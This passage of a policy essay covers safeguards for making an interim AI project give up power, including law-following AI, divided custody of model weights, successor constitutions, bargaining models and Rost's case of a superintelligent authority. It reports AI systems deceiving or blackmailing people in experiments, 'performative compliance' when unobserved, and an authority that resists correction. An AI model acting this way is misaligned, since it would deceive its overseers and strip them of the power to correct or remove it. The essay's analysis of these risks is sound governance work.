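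A ruler who can change the law can still make a takeover legal. In March 1933, after police had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, German legislators passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. An AI system that followed whatever the government published as law would have obeyed the cabinet. A system designed to check whether the vote was valid would have needed an interpretation of constitutional law and a way to decide which court's ruling to follow. Designers could reduce this problem by telling a system in advance to treat certain changes, such as cancelling elections, as invalid unless several named bodies approve them.

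There is also the technical problem of making AI systems obey reliably. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds the legal side of the proposal workable and identifies existing legal models, including one in Spain, for its central legal idea that an AI agent could have legal duties without being a legal person. But in experiments, some AI systems have deceived or blackmailed people despite instructions not to. An agent might therefore comply while its developers test it and stop when they are no longer watching, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance".

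Human soldiers differ from one another, so some will usually refuse a bad order even if most are persuaded to obey it, but copies of one AI system will mostly make the same mistake at the same time. If the committee can retrain its systems, it can also train them to stop refusing. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call law-following AI "plausibly desirable". That caution is fair, because nobody has yet established that such AI is reliable. Law-following AI would be a much stronger safeguard if retraining it required the same three signatures as using the weights.

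### Outside guarantors and a constitution in waiting

Other governments could promise that, if a holder refuses to leave, they will cut off trade, refuse to recognize the holder's decisions, or send troops. This helps when the holder needs them more than they need the holder, but these governments often know too little to act in time. In February 2021, Myanmar's army overthrew the civilian government with which it had been sharing power. *A brief explanation of the Myanmar coup*, a forum post, offers the tentative guess that pressure inside the country had been weak and that the transition relied more on foreign sanctions. Foreign observers knew less than the army's domestic opponents and misjudged how far they could trust its commitment. One coup and a guess about it are thin evidence, but the problem would probably be worse with AI because outsiders may not know what systems a project has.

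A guarantor also needs power of its own. If the project's systems could defeat the guarantor's army, the guarantor's promise to intervene would be no more credible than the committee's promise to leave.

Agreeing on a successor constitution beforehand avoids some of these problems. The parties would specify who will control the systems after the interim period, what rights everyone will have, and which court will settle disputes. They could also protect the committee's members from revenge, so that leaving is not too dangerous for them. Most important, the constitution would take effect on a set date unless the people it covers agreed on a better one.

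The successor constitution can have flaws, as long as it is fair enough that nobody would gain much by blocking a replacement and easy enough to amend once equal political liberty is restored. This is a reply to the objection that nobody can yet design good institutions for a world with superhuman AI, which is why Forethought prefers to settle the details later. South Africa's negotiators fixed the principles first and left the text to an elected assembly.

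The post on Myanmar also discusses why white South Africans accepted the African National Congress's promises to protect them. One theory is that the governing National Party was losing control anyway, so trusting its opponents was the best option it had left. An AI project with a growing lead would be in the opposite position, with less reason to settle each year.

### Bargaining with whoever holds the systems

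The members of Forethought's interim project would have to renegotiate its structure when the term ends, but they would not have to reach an agreement. Whoever holds power could consider every proposal and still reject them all. The terms the others can obtain depend mainly on what happens if the talks fail.

The mathematician John Nash developed a standard model of bargaining. In the simplest case, each side gets what it would have without an agreement, plus half of what the two sides gain by agreeing. Suppose the project's lead member and its partners are dividing control worth 100. Before the systems exist, each side would have 30 if the talks failed. Agreeing adds 40 in total, so each side gets 30 plus 20, or 50.

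Five years later, the lead member physically holds the decisive systems. If the talks fail, it keeps 80 and its partners get 5. Agreement adds only 15, which the two sides split equally, so the lead member ends up with 87.5 and its partners with 12.5. The lead member has kept its promise to renegotiate, but it now has seven eighths of the control.

Now suppose the agreement says that a successor constitution takes effect if the talks fail, giving each side 45. A deal would add 10, split equally, so each side would again end up with 50. This default helps the partners more than the duty to negotiate does, but it helps only if they can put it into effect. If the lead member could ignore the constitution and keep the systems, everyone in the talks would know that failure would still leave it with 80.

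When the talks began, Intelsat's partners could bargain with Comsat because they controlled the ground stations at the other end of its calls. An AI project's partners would need to control something the project needed just as much, such as the chips that hold part of the system or the signatures required to keep it running. They would also have to make sure the project did not become able to run without them before the talks.

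The lead member may also have the best advice. If it uses its AI systems to plan its negotiating strategy while its partners rely on older ones, it may win concessions that the partners would have refused if they had understood them.

### Can people revoke an authority far more capable than they are?

So far the holder of power has been a group of people with powerful AI systems. Rost considers a harder case, in which the authority is itself a superintelligent AI system with a limited task, such as checking whether countries are keeping a treaty. Rost assumes that several of the safeguards are already in place. Human institutions may override or dissolve the system and must periodically reauthorize it, and the system tries to carry out its task instead of pursuing its own goals.

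Rost tests this authority in six ways and finds structural failures in four. Better design might fix two of them: the dependence on a single system and the tendency of its task to grow. The other two would need new political theory. Citizens could not judge the authority's reasons if nobody could follow them. They would also be subject to domination, which the philosopher Philip Pettit defines as being exposed to someone's uncontrolled power to interfere, even if that power is never used.

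Revoking a superintelligent authority's power relies on checks that fail together, unlike those on a central bank. Understanding the authority's reasons, judging its performance and contesting its decisions all require people to evaluate something far more capable than they are. If three checks each fail 10 percent of the time, all three fail at once 0.1 percent of the time when their failures are independent, but 10 percent of the time when one weakness causes every failure.

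People can sometimes control those with greater abilities by judging their results. Patients can dismiss a surgeon without being able to operate, and voters can remove a finance minister without training in economics. Rost replies that a radically more capable authority could shape the measures people use to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures still reflect what people care about.

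This is a strong objection to revoking an authority for poor performance, but people can also end its power without judging its performance. A country can decide that every such authority ends after three years, however well it has done, and anyone can tell when three years have passed. Rost himself says that exercising an override must not require greater abilities than the overriding body has. A fixed term with no automatic renewal meets this requirement, at least for the decision to end the authority's power.

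Rost sees three obvious ways to ensure that the authority gives way to such a decision. It might value being corrected, but ensuring this is the unsolved problem of aligning AI with human goals. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for such a capable system. Or it might lack the ability to resist, but that contradicts the assumption that it is highly capable. Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that the authority would accept correction because it recognized the value of keeping people's trust. This would be welcome, but people could not rely on it, because the choice would be the authority's.

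People might also stop wanting to revoke the authority's power. Rost describes legislatures that see the authority doing well and give it one new task after another, each time by a proper vote. Crises and problems that cross the boundaries of its original job add more tasks. After twenty years, ending its power might mean handing the electricity grid to people who have never run one, so using the right to revoke would be a disaster even though the right still existed. Annual drills could prevent some of this. If human staff ran each service without the authority for a week every year, they would keep their skills, and everyone would learn whether the authority could be switched off.

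One reason to be cautious about Rost's result is that it concerns a single authority facing people who have no comparable help. Rost allows that several superintelligent systems checking one another might change the analysis. If citizens had AI advisers nearly as capable as the authority, the gap that mattered would be between the advisers and the authority. But someone would have to have kept the advisers independent, and citizens would still have to know whether to trust them. A weaker objection is that the result was inevitable, since the tests come from democratic theory and the authority is by definition beyond human understanding. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests.

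So people can probably revoke the power of a much more capable authority if the decision is simple and the authority can't interfere with the means of carrying it out, but probably not if they have to outthink it.

### What has to come first

The safeguards protect against different failures, so no single one is enough.

| How the exit could fail | Best safeguard | What defeats the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
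| Legislators renew the power from habit or loyalty | Rising majorities | A holder who ignores the vote |
| The holder changes the rules on ending its power | An outside judge and a ban on amendments | A holder who replaces the judges |
| The holder refuses to leave | Divided custody, with law-following AI | Secret copies, or retraining without permission |
| Overseers cannot check the holder's claims | Independent AI for public bodies | A rapidly growing gap in capability |
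| Talks about the next order fail | A successor constitution that takes effect by default | Nobody able to put it into effect |

Open refusal is the most important failure to prevent, because a holder who can safely refuse to leave can defeat every other safeguard. Rising majorities, outside judges and successor constitutions all depend on the holder obeying a decision. They can work while the holder needs soldiers, officials and suppliers who respect that decision. Once the holder no longer needs such people, these safeguards show that it is in the wrong but do not remove it. Outside guarantors and a duty to renegotiate also lose their force at that point.

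Divided custody and law-following AI might keep working longer, since they limit what the holder can do with the systems. Each may also still protect against misuse when the other fails. Suppose the committee has a 10 percent chance of copying the weights unnoticed and a 20 percent chance of training the copy to obey unlawful orders. If these are independent, it has a 2 percent chance of getting a copy that obeys unlawful orders. Engineers who can do one may be able to do the other, so the real chance is probably higher, but it should still be lower than with either safeguard alone.

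Divided custody is therefore the central part of the combination that covers the most failures. The custodians would renew the project's licenses only after a legislature voted to continue the project, and each vote would require a larger majority than the last. They would have independent AI to help them check the project's claims, and the project would need their approval for any retraining. If the legislature voted to end the project or failed to renew it, the licenses would expire and the successor constitution would take effect. Some custodians should answer to countries outside the project, because the project's own members may all gain from keeping it.

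This combination of safeguards would slow the project, and speed was one of the reasons for having it. But a government can't wait until the danger has passed to set them up. Custody has to be in place before there is anything worth copying, and developers have to train systems to follow the law before the committee can train them to follow only its orders. Partners have to agree on the successor constitution while failed talks would still hurt both sides. If the project is too urgent to wait for these arrangements, the public should assume that the return of power is not secure when deciding whether to allow it.
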